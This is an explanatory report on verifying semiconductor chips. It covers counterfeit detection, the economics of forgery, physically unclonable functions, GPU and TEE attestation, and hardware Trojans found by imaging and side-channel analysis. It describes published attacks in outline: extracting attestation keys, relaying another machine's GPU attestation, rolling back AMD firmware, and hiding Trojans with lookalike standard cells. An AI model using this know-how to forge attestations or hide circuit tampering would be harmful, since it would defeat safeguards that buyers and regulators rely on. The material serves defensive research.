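One lot of memory chips passed the standard solvent test but failed the stronger one, which is consistent with Sharpe's 2009 warning. Every test except visual inspection failed to flag at least one purchase that the laboratory later called a suspected counterfeit.

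The perfect score for visual inspection does not show that it catches every counterfeit. SMT used the same tests to decide which parts were suspect, so a counterfeit that passed them all would have counted as genuine. GAO also bought from among the cheapest offers, and for five of the purchases it asked for date codes later than the end of production, which no honest seller could have supplied.

### Did the shortages change what is faked?

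Shortages should attract counterfeiters, because desperate buyers pay more and check less. Capacitors, which store charge, fit this pattern. Akhoundov counted 165 reports of suspect capacitors during the 2019 capacitor shortage and six in 2024. But parts that were readily available from authorised sellers appeared in the 2024 reports more than twice as often as parts with long waiting times. That comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how many parts of each kind were on the market.

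Reports of suspect memory chips fell slightly in 2025, despite the memory shortage that began with the AI boom. Programmable logic became the most reported type that year, with more than 15% of the total. Akhoundov also found that 60% of the reported parts were obsolete and 36% were still in production, so buying only current parts is not a reliable defence. Checking parts against a list of known counterfeits wouldn't be reliable either, since 81% of the reported parts had never been reported before.

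Reports from 2026 suggest that counterfeiting of consumer memory is changing. In June, the memory-module makers G.Skill and V-Color found large numbers of nearly indistinguishable copies of their current-generation DDR5 products on Chinese online marketplaces, according to CNews' *Онлайн-магазины наводнила поддельная память DDR5 знаменитых брендов. От оригинала не отличить* (2026). In a much cruder case from August, a buyer removed the heat spreader from a dead Kingston module and found relabelled chips from the previous generation, DDR4, soldered to a DDR5 board, according to Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026).

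Small manufacturers are worried too. The Finnish phone maker Jolla stress-tests every batch of chips it receives to make sure they are new and not salvaged from old devices, according to 快科技's *没有配额就出局！内存荒持续至2027年* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. In Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*, the head of the phone maker Fairphone says memory now makes up almost 60% of the cost of materials in a $400 phone.

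Used memory is only counterfeit if the seller hides its history. *Commodore drops Callback flip phone by $100* (James, 2026) describes a phone that openly uses recycled memory as standard, with new chips available at extra cost. Judging by the 2026 reports, the shortage has probably drawn counterfeiters towards consumer memory modules, though none of the reports gives a count of counterfeits. There is no comparable evidence yet for industrial or military parts, but buyers of those parts may soon face the same pressure. A panel at the University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* discussed the return of rationing and long waiting times for components. A course at the symposium covered the 2026 updates to the AS6171 test standard.

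### Marks added by the manufacturer

Manufacturers can also add a mark that is hard to copy. Koushanfar and colleagues point out that counterfeiters can forge ordinary serial numbers, whether they are printed or burned into a chip's fuses.

In 2012 the Missile Defense Agency was looking into DNA marks for new parts, according to Live Science's *These US Weapons Suspected of Counterfeit Parts*. The supplier adds a chosen DNA sequence to an ink or coating, and a laboratory can later swab the chip and look for it. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the US military, began requiring DNA marks on microcircuits late that year. There is little public evidence of how many counterfeits the marks exposed. A DNA mark proves only that someone with the right ink handled the chip. If a distributor marks a counterfeit by mistake, the mark makes it more convincing.

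DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a more ambitious programme called SHIELD in 2014. The goal was a separate die about a tenth of a millimetre wide, costing less than a cent, that manufacturers could place inside a chip's package without connecting it to the chip. A handheld reader would power the die and send it a challenge. The die would return an encrypted answer, along with any signs of tampering that its sensors had recorded. These were design targets, and the dies do not appear to have come into routine use in commercial chips.

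RAPTOR, a detector developed at Purdue University, uses gold nanoparticles scattered at random in a chip's packaging. The manufacturer photographs them through a microscope and stores the pattern. A later inspector takes another photograph, and software compares the particles' sizes and the distances between them. The check takes 80 milliseconds. To pass, a counterfeiter would have to put every particle back in its original place. The main difficulty was training the software to distinguish tampering from natural wear (Dumé, 2024, *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips*).

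Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* (2024) gives a detection rate of 97.6% for RAPTOR, its deep-learning method, under worst-case assumptions, beating the best of three older methods by 6.4%. But the researchers simulated the tampering, and a determined counterfeiter may find changes that the simulation left out. In September 2024, Purdue still called RAPTOR a proof of concept and was looking for industrial partners.

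None of these marks helps with chips that left the factory without one, which is a serious limitation because most reported counterfeits are of obsolete parts.

### When does forgery pay?

A simple model shows what each defence can achieve. Forgery pays when

(1 − p) × G > C + p × F

Here p is the chance of detection, G the gain from a successful sale, C the cost of making the counterfeit and F the penalty if the buyer detects it. Rearranging gives the highest detection rate at which forgery still pays:

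p < (G − C) / (G + F)

Suppose a counterfeiter spends $10 on a chip and sells it for $100. If the only consequence of detection is a lost sale, F is zero and counterfeiting is profitable until buyers catch 90% of the chips. If detection also brings an average penalty of $400, that threshold falls to 18%.

Tests raise p only when buyers use them. If buyers test 20% of chips with a method that catches 95% of counterfeits, p is 19%. Improving the method to 99% raises p to just under 20%, while testing twice as many chips with the original method raises it to 38%. Better tests can also raise C, because the counterfeiter needs better coatings or cleaner salvage. Marks that are hard to copy raise both p and C. Sharpe's proposal to ban exports of scrap circuit boards would raise C by making the raw material scarcer.

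Prosecution and blacklisting raise F only if someone can find the seller. GAO found that two of its vendors used different names but gave identical payment details. There may have been an innocent reason, but a seller who can easily change names has little to fear from a blacklist. Finding sellers also depends on people reporting suspect parts. In one case from the Senate hearing, a laboratory told a distributor that its transistors were suspect, but the distributor didn't warn a customer who had already bought some.

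Shortages raise G. Manufacturers can lower it by keeping old parts in production, and buyers can do so by stocking up early or redesigning equipment to use current parts.

Some buyers don't want to detect counterfeits, contrary to the model's assumption. A guide in Shenzhen told Sharpe in 2008 that local manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits at 70% below the genuine price, although up to 15% might not work. At that failure rate, each working chip cost about 35% of the genuine price (0.30 / 0.85). The saving disappears if the buyer has to pay for later failures. Replacing suspect memory chips in the computers of one US missile system cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. Making contractors pay such costs gives them a reason to test, which raises p.

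### Why a failed test needs a second test

Testing more chips also produces more false alarms. Suppose 1% of a batch of 10,000 chips are counterfeit, and a test has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of counterfeits) and 98% specificity (it passes 98% of genuine chips). It flags 95 of the 100 counterfeits and 198 of the 9,900 genuine chips. Only 95 of the 293 flagged chips, or about 32%, are counterfeit.

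A buyer who rejected every flagged chip would therefore throw away two genuine chips for each counterfeit, and might accuse an honest supplier. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged chips, would flag about 90 of the counterfeits again and four of the genuine chips. About 96% of the chips that failed both tests would be counterfeit. However, the two tests together would miss about ten counterfeits instead of five.

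Combining two tests works only if they make their mistakes independently. If an inspector flags genuine chips because the manufacturer changed its logo, a second inspector with the same reference photograph will probably flag them too. The second test should use a different kind of evidence, such as the die or the composition of the leads.

An electrical test is a poor way to clear a chip that has failed another test. In ERAI's 2025 data, twice as many suspected counterfeits had passed an electrical test as had failed one. If the same ratio held here, clearing every flagged chip that passed would release about 63 of the 95 counterfeits. The true figure could be higher because, according to Akhoundov, companies often leave passing results out of their reports.

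How far a buyer can trust a test result also depends on where the chips came from. If 30% of a broker's stock is counterfeit, about 95% of the chips flagged by the same first test are counterfeit, but so are about 2% of the chips that pass, compared with 0.05% in the first batch. A buyer using a trusted source should retest the chips that fail before rejecting them, while a buyer using a doubtful source also needs to retest the chips that pass, especially if the failure of one chip could disable an aircraft.

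## How can a chip prove its own identity?

A buyer could skip much of the laboratory work if the chip could prove its own identity. Anyone who has read a printed serial number or an electronic chip ID (ECID) can copy it. A physical unclonable function (PUF) and a secret key with a maker's certificate are harder to forge, because an inspector can send the chip a challenge that no other chip should be able to respond to correctly.

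| Identity | How an inspector checks it | What a forger has to copy or change |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Reads the package | The ink or laser marking |
| ECID | Reads the number through the chip's test pins | The number, by writing it into another die or altering the fuses that hold it |
| PUF | Sends a challenge and compares the response with an earlier one | The chip's responses, by recording or predicting them |
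| Secret key with certificate | Sends a random number and checks the signature on the reply | The chip's secret key, or the maker's key for signing certificates |

### A number in the silicon

Counterfeiters sand off and reprint markings, so a printed serial number stops only careless ones. The factory writes the ECID into the die itself during wafer testing, usually by blowing some of a row of microscopic fuses, as the blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The ECID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector with a standard adapter can read it through four or five pins on the circuit board without opening the package. If the maker's records link the ECID to a part and a grade, the inspector can detect even a chip with perfectly forged markings.

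A forger can blow more fuses but cannot electrically restore a blown one, so he can change a 0 to a 1 but not a 1 to a 0. If ECIDs were random 64-bit numbers, the chance that he could turn one chip's ECID into another specific ECID this way would be (3/4)^64, or about one in 100 million. Real ECIDs are less random, since dies from the same wafer share most of their digits. To rebuild a fuse, he would have to open the package and work on the bare die with a focused ion beam, and a laboratory might later find signs of repackaging.

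The larger weakness is that an ECID isn't secret. A cloner can read the number from one genuine chip and write it into the blank fuses of a new die. An inspector would notice only if the same number turned up twice, and spotting the repeat requires a database of ECIDs.

### A fingerprint made by chance

A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses unintended differences between chips that even the original manufacturer can't reproduce in a second chip. A common example is the SRAM start-up pattern, which laboratories also use to look for wear. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes the memory address as the challenge and the start-up values as the response.

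The manufacturer enrols the chip by sending it a set of challenges and storing the responses. Years later, an inspector sends one of those challenges again and compares the new response with the stored one. The two responses rarely match exactly, because temperature, supply voltage and ageing change how some cells start up, so the inspector accepts the chip if the number of differing bits is below a threshold.

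If each bit of a 256-bit response is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the rest, the responses of two chips will differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. An acceptance threshold of 64 differing bits is eight standard deviations below that average, so the chance that a wrong chip passes by luck is less than one in a quadrillion.

The right chip must also pass. If noise flips each bit with 10% probability, the chip's new response will differ from its stored one in 25.6 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.8. The threshold is again eight standard deviations away, now above the average. If heat and years of use raise that probability to 20%, the average rises to 51.2 bits and the standard deviation to 6.4. The threshold is then only two standard deviations away, and the inspector would reject the right chip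 about 2% of the time.

All of this assumes that the bits vary independently. If they instead came in groups of four that always agreed, the response would contain only 64 independent bits, the standard deviation between chips would double to 16, and about one wrong chip in 26,000 would pass. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list manufacturing variations affecting whole wafers or regions of a die, which could well make neighbouring bits similar. A manufacturer should therefore measure the differences between many real chips before trusting the formula.

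A tolerance of 64 bits works for recognising a fingerprint but not for making a secret key, because one wrong bit produces a different key. Designers who want a key add error correction. In a simple scheme, the chip picks a random key at enrolment, makes 15 copies of each key bit, and combines each copy with one response bit, flipping the copy if the response bit is 1. It stores the result, known as helper data, which reveals nothing about the key as long as the response bits are truly random. To recover the key, the chip undoes the flips using a new, slightly noisy response and takes a majority vote among each set of 15 copies. If each response bit has a 10% chance of differing from its enrolment value, a 128-bit key comes out wrong in about 0.4% of attempts, compared with two-thirds of attempts if the chip makes only five copies. The 15-copy scheme needs 1,920 response bits for a 128-bit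 key, so practical designs use more efficient codes.

Since nobody can copy the physical variations, attackers try to predict the responses. Some PUFs send two signals along paths that the challenge selects, and the response depends on which signal arrives first. Each result depends on the sum of a modest number of delays, so a program given enough challenges and their responses can estimate the delays and predict the other responses. The attacker has to intercept those exchanges or have the chip for a while, but doesn't need to open it.

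Researchers published such modelling attacks in 2010, and work on both attacks and defences has continued. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) presents a design meant to resist machine learning, and *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) offers a way to judge how well a design resists it. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi's survey includes a nanowire PUF from 2025. The models its designers tested predicted its responses with less than 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but that figure covers only the attacks they tried. In the 256-bit example, a model with 62% accuracy would pass less than once in 100,000 attempts, while one with 75% accuracy would pass about half the time.

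An SRAM PUF has no such formula to learn, because each cell settles separately. But it offers few challenges, and an attacker who can read the whole memory at start-up has the complete fingerprint. That is a good reason to keep the response inside the chip and use it only to produce a key. Unlike an ordinary stored key, the secret isn't in memory while the power is off.

Chips not designed as PUFs can have fingerprints too. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used ordinary software to measure tiny timing differences inside Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Their classifier distinguished individual Blackwell-generation dies with 100% accuracy. The method needs no key from Nvidia and no special access, so a customer who rents a GPU could use it to check that the provider hasn't swapped the chip. However,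 the perfect score doesn't measure how often an outside chip would pass, because picking the right chip from a known group is easier than rejecting an unfamiliar one.

### A key that the maker vouches for

Each of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs identifies itself with a private key and a certificate. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The certificate is a statement, signed by the maker, that this public key belongs to one of its chips. A forger has to extract the private key from a chip or steal the key the maker uses to sign certificates. AMD keeps its top signing key in dedicated secure hardware and uses it only to certify one key for each processor family. Each family's key then certifies the individual chips (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

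Such a scheme depends on a root of trust, a component that the other safeguards rely on but cannot check. In a chip, it usually consists of a secret stored in fuses and a small start-up program in permanent memory. Because neither can change after manufacture, a mistake in either may last as long as the chip.

Nvidia publishes few details of its root of trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs how the H100, a widely used AI chip, attests to its identity, based on intercepted messages between the GPU and its driver. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses, and only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. At start-up, the GPU computes hashes of its firmware, which are short digests that change if anyone alters even one bit. It combines these hashes, called measurements, with a secret stored in its fuses to produce a second key,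 the attestation key, and certifies that key with the identity key.

A check then goes as follows:

1. The customer's checking program, called the verifier, generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates. They link the attestation key to the GPU's identity key, and the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
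3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests a report from the GPU. The report contains 64 measurement records and the random number, and the GPU signs it with the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and the number.
5. It downloads Nvidia's signed lists of correct measurements for the driver and the GPU's built-in firmware, and compares them with the report.

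Nvidia's guide to the results, *GPU Claims*, also lists checks for whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is active. If Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, the result carries a warning. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar combination of signed reports for the newer Blackwell generation.

The random number prevents replay attacks. Without it, an attacker could record one valid report and resend it long after the chip had gone elsewhere. The signature covers the number along with the rest of the report, so an old report contains the wrong number, and changing the number invalidates the signature. If the number has 256 bits and the attacker has recorded a billion reports, the chance that any of them contains the next number is about one in 10^68. The verifier also sends a random number with its revocation query, so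 an attacker can't answer with an old message from before the revocation.

Revocation is useful only if Nvidia learns that a key has leaked and the verifier checks whether that key has been revoked. Checking for revocation also makes verification depend on Nvidia's servers. Intel runs a service that checks Intel processors and passes the GPU evidence on to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is slow, the random number can expire before the check finishes, and if the service is down, the customer gets an error.

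A failed check doesn't prove tampering either. On some H100-generation GPUs, Nvidia's diagnostic software permanently switches off faulty memory channels so the customer can keep using the chip. The repair changes the measurements, and Nvidia has warned that several older drivers treat the repaired chips as suspect.

### Extracting the keys

Nvidia's protected mode works with a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor. A TEE is a protected area whose contents even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change. The main processor has its own attestation key, and several recent attacks have targeted such keys.

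Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment to observe traffic between the processor and its memory. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. With an extracted key, they could sign false reports for any software on any processor. On AMD's recent server chips, they recovered signing keys from a program inside the TEE, but not AMD's attestation key.

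They got past Nvidia's check by using the forged Intel report to present a genuine attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. They didn't need to extract a key from a GPU, and they could then run GPU work with no protection.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist such physical attacks. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintained the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can repair the memory encryption in current processors. The Hacker News (October 2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

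The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre and worries about malicious software. It gives an export-control officer little assurance, because the suspected smuggler owns the building and can spend weeks alone with the machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral party host any machine whose attestations matter, so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access. An officer checking exported chips usually can't arrange that.

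The second important attack needs no physical tampering. AMD designed its attestation keys so that breaking old firmware wouldn't let an attacker impersonate new firmware. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed and applies a one-way function to it repeatedly. Firmware version v receives the value after 255 − v rounds:

seed(v) = H^(255 − v)(root seed)

Firmware version 10 can compute the seed for version 9 by applying the function H once more, but it can't compute the seed for version 11, because that would mean running H backwards. Anyone who has the root seed can compute the seed for every version.

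In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the root seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of server processors with this scheme. Their attack uses only software, but the attacker must control the whole host machine, including the firmware it loads. With the seed, the attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step of the attack a legacy problem that the company dealt with in 2021 and says it does not work on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second step in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was needed because that step depended on the first. But Shen and Qin assume that the attacker can reinstall old firmware, which the chip's permanent start-up program doesn't prevent. Keeping the firmware current therefore protects an honest owner from outsiders, but it doesn't protect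 a verifier from a dishonest owner, who can reinstall the old version, extract the seed and then report the new version. The finding covers one processor generation.

AMD sometimes releases fixes for problems it considers out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another attack that requires physical access and listed firmware fixes for four series of server processors, the first released in November 2025. AMD described the fixes as an extra layer of defence. Such fixes are possible when the weakness is in firmware that the maker can replace.

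Nvidia's threat model also excludes opening a GPU to probe its wiring. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to ruin the chip, because modern packages have many dense layers. Their study also shows that outsiders can check little for themselves. Nvidia's public talk and its patents name different security processors as the source of the attestation report, and the researchers could not determine with certainty which one produces it.

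### What a valid answer leaves open

A valid reply to a fresh challenge proves that something holding the chip's private key was switched on and reachable at the time. If the key has never left the chip, the chip itself produced the reply. An H100's reply also shows which firmware the chip measured at start-up. A valid reply is much better evidence of origin than a marking or an ECID, and it can expose a relabelled chip because it includes the hardware model. It can also help against overproduction, because a foundry that makes extra dies from the real masks can't certify them if the chip designer keeps control of the signing key.

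Attestation doesn't establish a chip's condition. A GPU that has run for years can still produce a valid signature, just as a new one can, so a buyer can't rely on attestation to detect a used chip sold as new.

A valid answer doesn't show where the chip is. Using a new random number for each challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old answer, but the attacker can still relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and pass back its answer. *PRA-TLS* (2026) partly addresses this with two protected programs that derive the same key from the hardware of the machine they share. One encrypts the random number, and the other has to decrypt it. If the attestation came from a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. This ties the answer to one computer, but that computer could be anywhere. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,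 a think tank, treats proof of identity as one part of a location check, which also needs evidence of distance, such as timed replies.

Ownership also needs separate evidence. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a developer who works with TEEs distinguishes measuring a machine's software from establishing who physically controls the machine. The developer could run Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement, and the Intel attestation would look just like one from a Google data centre, because Google signs no statement of which processors it holds.

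Intel has designed such a statement, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls. The tools for it were not yet available when the post appeared. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise has a trusted organisation endorse its own machines, and assumes that attackers can't physically reach them. Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE projects are adopting lists of approved processors or checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud. All these measures depend on the honesty of whoever vouches for the machine. The Malaysian shell company that passed an inspection and then shipped its AI chips to China could have signed a truthful endorsement on the day of the inspection.

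A valid signature also doesn't show that the circuits are unmodified. Nvidia's attestation measures firmware and configuration, not transistors, although Nvidia describes it as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. If someone altered the design before the factory burned in the identity key, Nvidia would certify the altered chip like any other. A hardware Trojan elsewhere on the die could stay inactive during every check, so the chip would still give valid responses.

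## Can anyone check that a chip does only what its maker says?

Nobody can yet check that a whole modern processor does only what its maker says. Tests can confirm that a chip performs the functions listed on its data sheet, but hidden functions aren't listed there, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. An adder is an easy case, because the same input always gives the same output. Most circuits also have memory, so their output depends on what happened earlier. A circuit with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, about 10^301, and a complete test would have to try every input in every state the circuit can reach.

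Engineers therefore test a small selection of inputs, chosen mainly to reveal manufacturing faults. This works well for accidental faults but not for a function designed to stay hidden. If the function responds to only one 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values a second would take 585 years on average to find it.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan, a hidden and malicious change to a chip's circuits, can be introduced at several stages. During design, it can come from a circuit block bought from another company, a corrupted design tool or a dishonest employee. Later, someone can alter the finished layout on its way to the foundry, or change the photomasks or the manufacturing process. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the files could be enough to introduce a Trojan without the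 rest of the factory knowing.

Trojans also differ in what activates them. An always-on Trojan runs whenever the chip does, so it leaves a constant trace that a tester might measure. A triggered Trojan activates only when the chip receives a rare input or a sequence of inputs, or enters a particular internal state, and it may leave almost no trace until then. Either kind might leak an encryption key or shut the chip down.

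An inspector can look for a change made at the foundry by comparing the chip with its design. This comparison won't reveal a change that was already in the design, including a backdoor the maker added deliberately, because the chip and the design will match. A match therefore gives little assurance to a buyer who distrusts the maker, and the buyer usually can't get the design files anyway.

Engineers can search the design itself before manufacture. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models are used to do this and includes a case study on one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator. Designers can also try to lay out the chip so that an attacker at the foundry has no room to change it. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers.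 Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### Demonstrated Trojans and disputed reports

Researchers have demonstrated many Trojans, usually in design files or programmable chips. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes some for accelerators that run AI models. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Perez and Pagliarini gave a demonstration in manufactured silicon.

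The evidence for Trojans in commercial chips is much weaker. In 2012 the researchers Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a hidden way into a programmable chip with military uses. Its maker, Microsemi, denied building in a way to bypass the chip's security, and what they found could have been a leftover test function rather than a malicious addition. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Even if true, the report would be evidence of an extra part on a circuit board, not of a change inside a die.

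There is good evidence that hardware Trojans are possible, but apparently no one has publicly confirmed one in a commercial die. That is only mildly reassuring, because so few people have the equipment to look for them.

### Three ways to look inside

| Check | What it needs | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing images of the die with the design | The layout files and an electron microscope | No |
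| Measuring power use or radio emissions | A working chip and a repeatable task, and often known genuine chips | Yes |
| Reverse-engineering the circuit | Several samples, equipment for removing layers, and expert analysts | No |

The most informative public test of image comparison is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they couldn't insert Trojans into finished chips, so Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the design files instead. His colleagues then had to find the differences between the chips and the files without being told where he had made changes.

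Designers assemble most digital circuits from standard cells, which are small, ready-made logic circuits from a library for each manufacturing process. One team compared chips with designs that had been altered to differ from them in ten places each. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the design showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different cell from the one in the design. To look for these differences, the team milled and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest circuit layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

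| Generation | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, so only about 7% of the cells it flagged had actually been changed. That is tolerable because a person can check a few hundred pictures. Some false alarms came from dirt. A single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

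The software missed three changes, all among the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Six trials are too few to estimate the miss rate for such changes reliably, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The changes were also placed at random, whereas a real attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to count such replacements. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. All four libraries contained cells that do different jobs but look the same or nearly the same. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. In most of the similar pairs, one cell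 outputs the opposite of the other.

Better images of the same kind can't distinguish cells whose vias are in identical places. Imaging that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might, but Dorschel's team expects it to be costly and difficult over a whole die. The researchers also suspect that the problem will be worse in newer generations of chips, because tighter layouts leave less room for variety. The evidence for this so far comes mainly from one 28-nanometre cell library.

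The improved software found all 24 cells replaced at random in the 2023 test, including the three that the original software had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where the software mistook bright spots for vias. The perfect detection score applies only to the random replacements. The software could not reliably tell the identical pairs apart.

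To show what an attacker could do with lookalikes, the team changed only a few cells in the design of a small processor so that it treated every program as fully privileged. They checked the altered design in simulation but never manufactured it. It had no trigger, so a test program that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that waited for a signal would need many more changes, giving an inspector more to find.

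The remedy is for designers to avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. An attacker can still insert one of these cells, but it will no longer look like the cell that belongs there. In the 28-nanometre processor, avoiding them increased the area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. But designers have to do this before manufacture, and it works only against attackers who swap standard cells. A foundry that secretly changed how it treats the silicon could alter a circuit without changing its visible layout.

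### Rebuilding the circuit

Someone checking a chip without its design files has to reconstruct the circuit from the chip itself. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on this kind of reverse engineering. Analysts often start by cutting one chip in half to see how thick its layers are. They then remove the layers of another chip one at a time, photograph each, and stitch thousands of pictures together. Software traces the wires and identifies the logic gates to produce a netlist, a list of the gates and their connections.

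Removing a layer can damage the one below, so a perfect netlist requires several copies of the chip. Software can then group the gates into registers and arithmetic units, but experts still have to work out by hand what the whole circuit is for. Most of this software is also designed for error-free netlists, which imaging rarely produces.

Published research on verifying chips is far behind current manufacturing. Among papers on manufactured chips that state the process generation, most cover 180 to 28 nanometres, generations introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four address chips with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that came into use around 2012, and none address the gate-all-around transistors that began to replace them around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current generations.

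That may be too strong, because the reviewers' evidence comes from public research. Government and defence laboratories do much of the practical work and publish little of it, so they may be further ahead. The public results are also hard to confirm. The reviewers could reproduce the main findings of only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because the data or software needed for the others had never been released.

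### Listening to a working chip

Imaging a chip destroys it, so buyers can't image the chips they want to use. A chip's power use and radio emissions reflect what its circuits are doing, and measuring them does no damage. Thummala and colleagues developed a power-based method that learns only from untampered examples. They recorded a microcontroller's power use while it encrypted data, 2,000 times with normal firmware and 2,000 times with tampered firmware. When set to flag 1% of the normal recordings, the method caught 93.2% of the tampered ones.

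The average hides large differences between kinds of tampering. In separate tests, the method caught 99.8% of recordings with an added delay but only 52.6% of those in which the firmware changed one bit of the output. It caught none of the recordings from a chip with a hidden command, because the encryption task never used that command and a measurement can't reveal a function that stays idle.

All the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, so the results don't reflect the natural differences between chips, which can be large. The tampering was also in the firmware, not the silicon. Even if the error rates held for whole chips, screening 10,000 genuine ones would send about 100 to a laboratory that needs days or weeks for each.

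Two experiments with radio emissions used no genuine chips for comparison. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) loaded an encryption circuit with four Trojans into an FPGA. Their software sorts recordings of the emissions into groups and raises an alarm if a second, clearly distinct group appears. The test inputs triggered the Trojans, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a dormant one. A chip also passes if less than about 20% of its recorded behaviour looks abnormal, although the researchers expect triggered Trojans to appear in only 2 to 5% of recordings.

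*Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) looked for always-on Trojans by analysing a circuit's electromagnetic emissions over shorter and longer periods. The clean circuit's patterns changed with the time scale, while the two Trojans tested produced more persistent patterns. The method is more promising for always-on Trojans because they are active whenever the chip is tested. But the results depend on the probe's position and how noisy the surroundings are, and this test also used only a small circuit on an FPGA.

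### From a square millimetre to an AI accelerator

The chips in the 2023 study measured about one or two square millimetres. Suppose an AI accelerator has a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that chipmakers can print in one piece. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to photograph the lowest layer. At the same error rate, the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. A person could check these in about 830 hours at ten seconds each, so imaging is the bigger problem.

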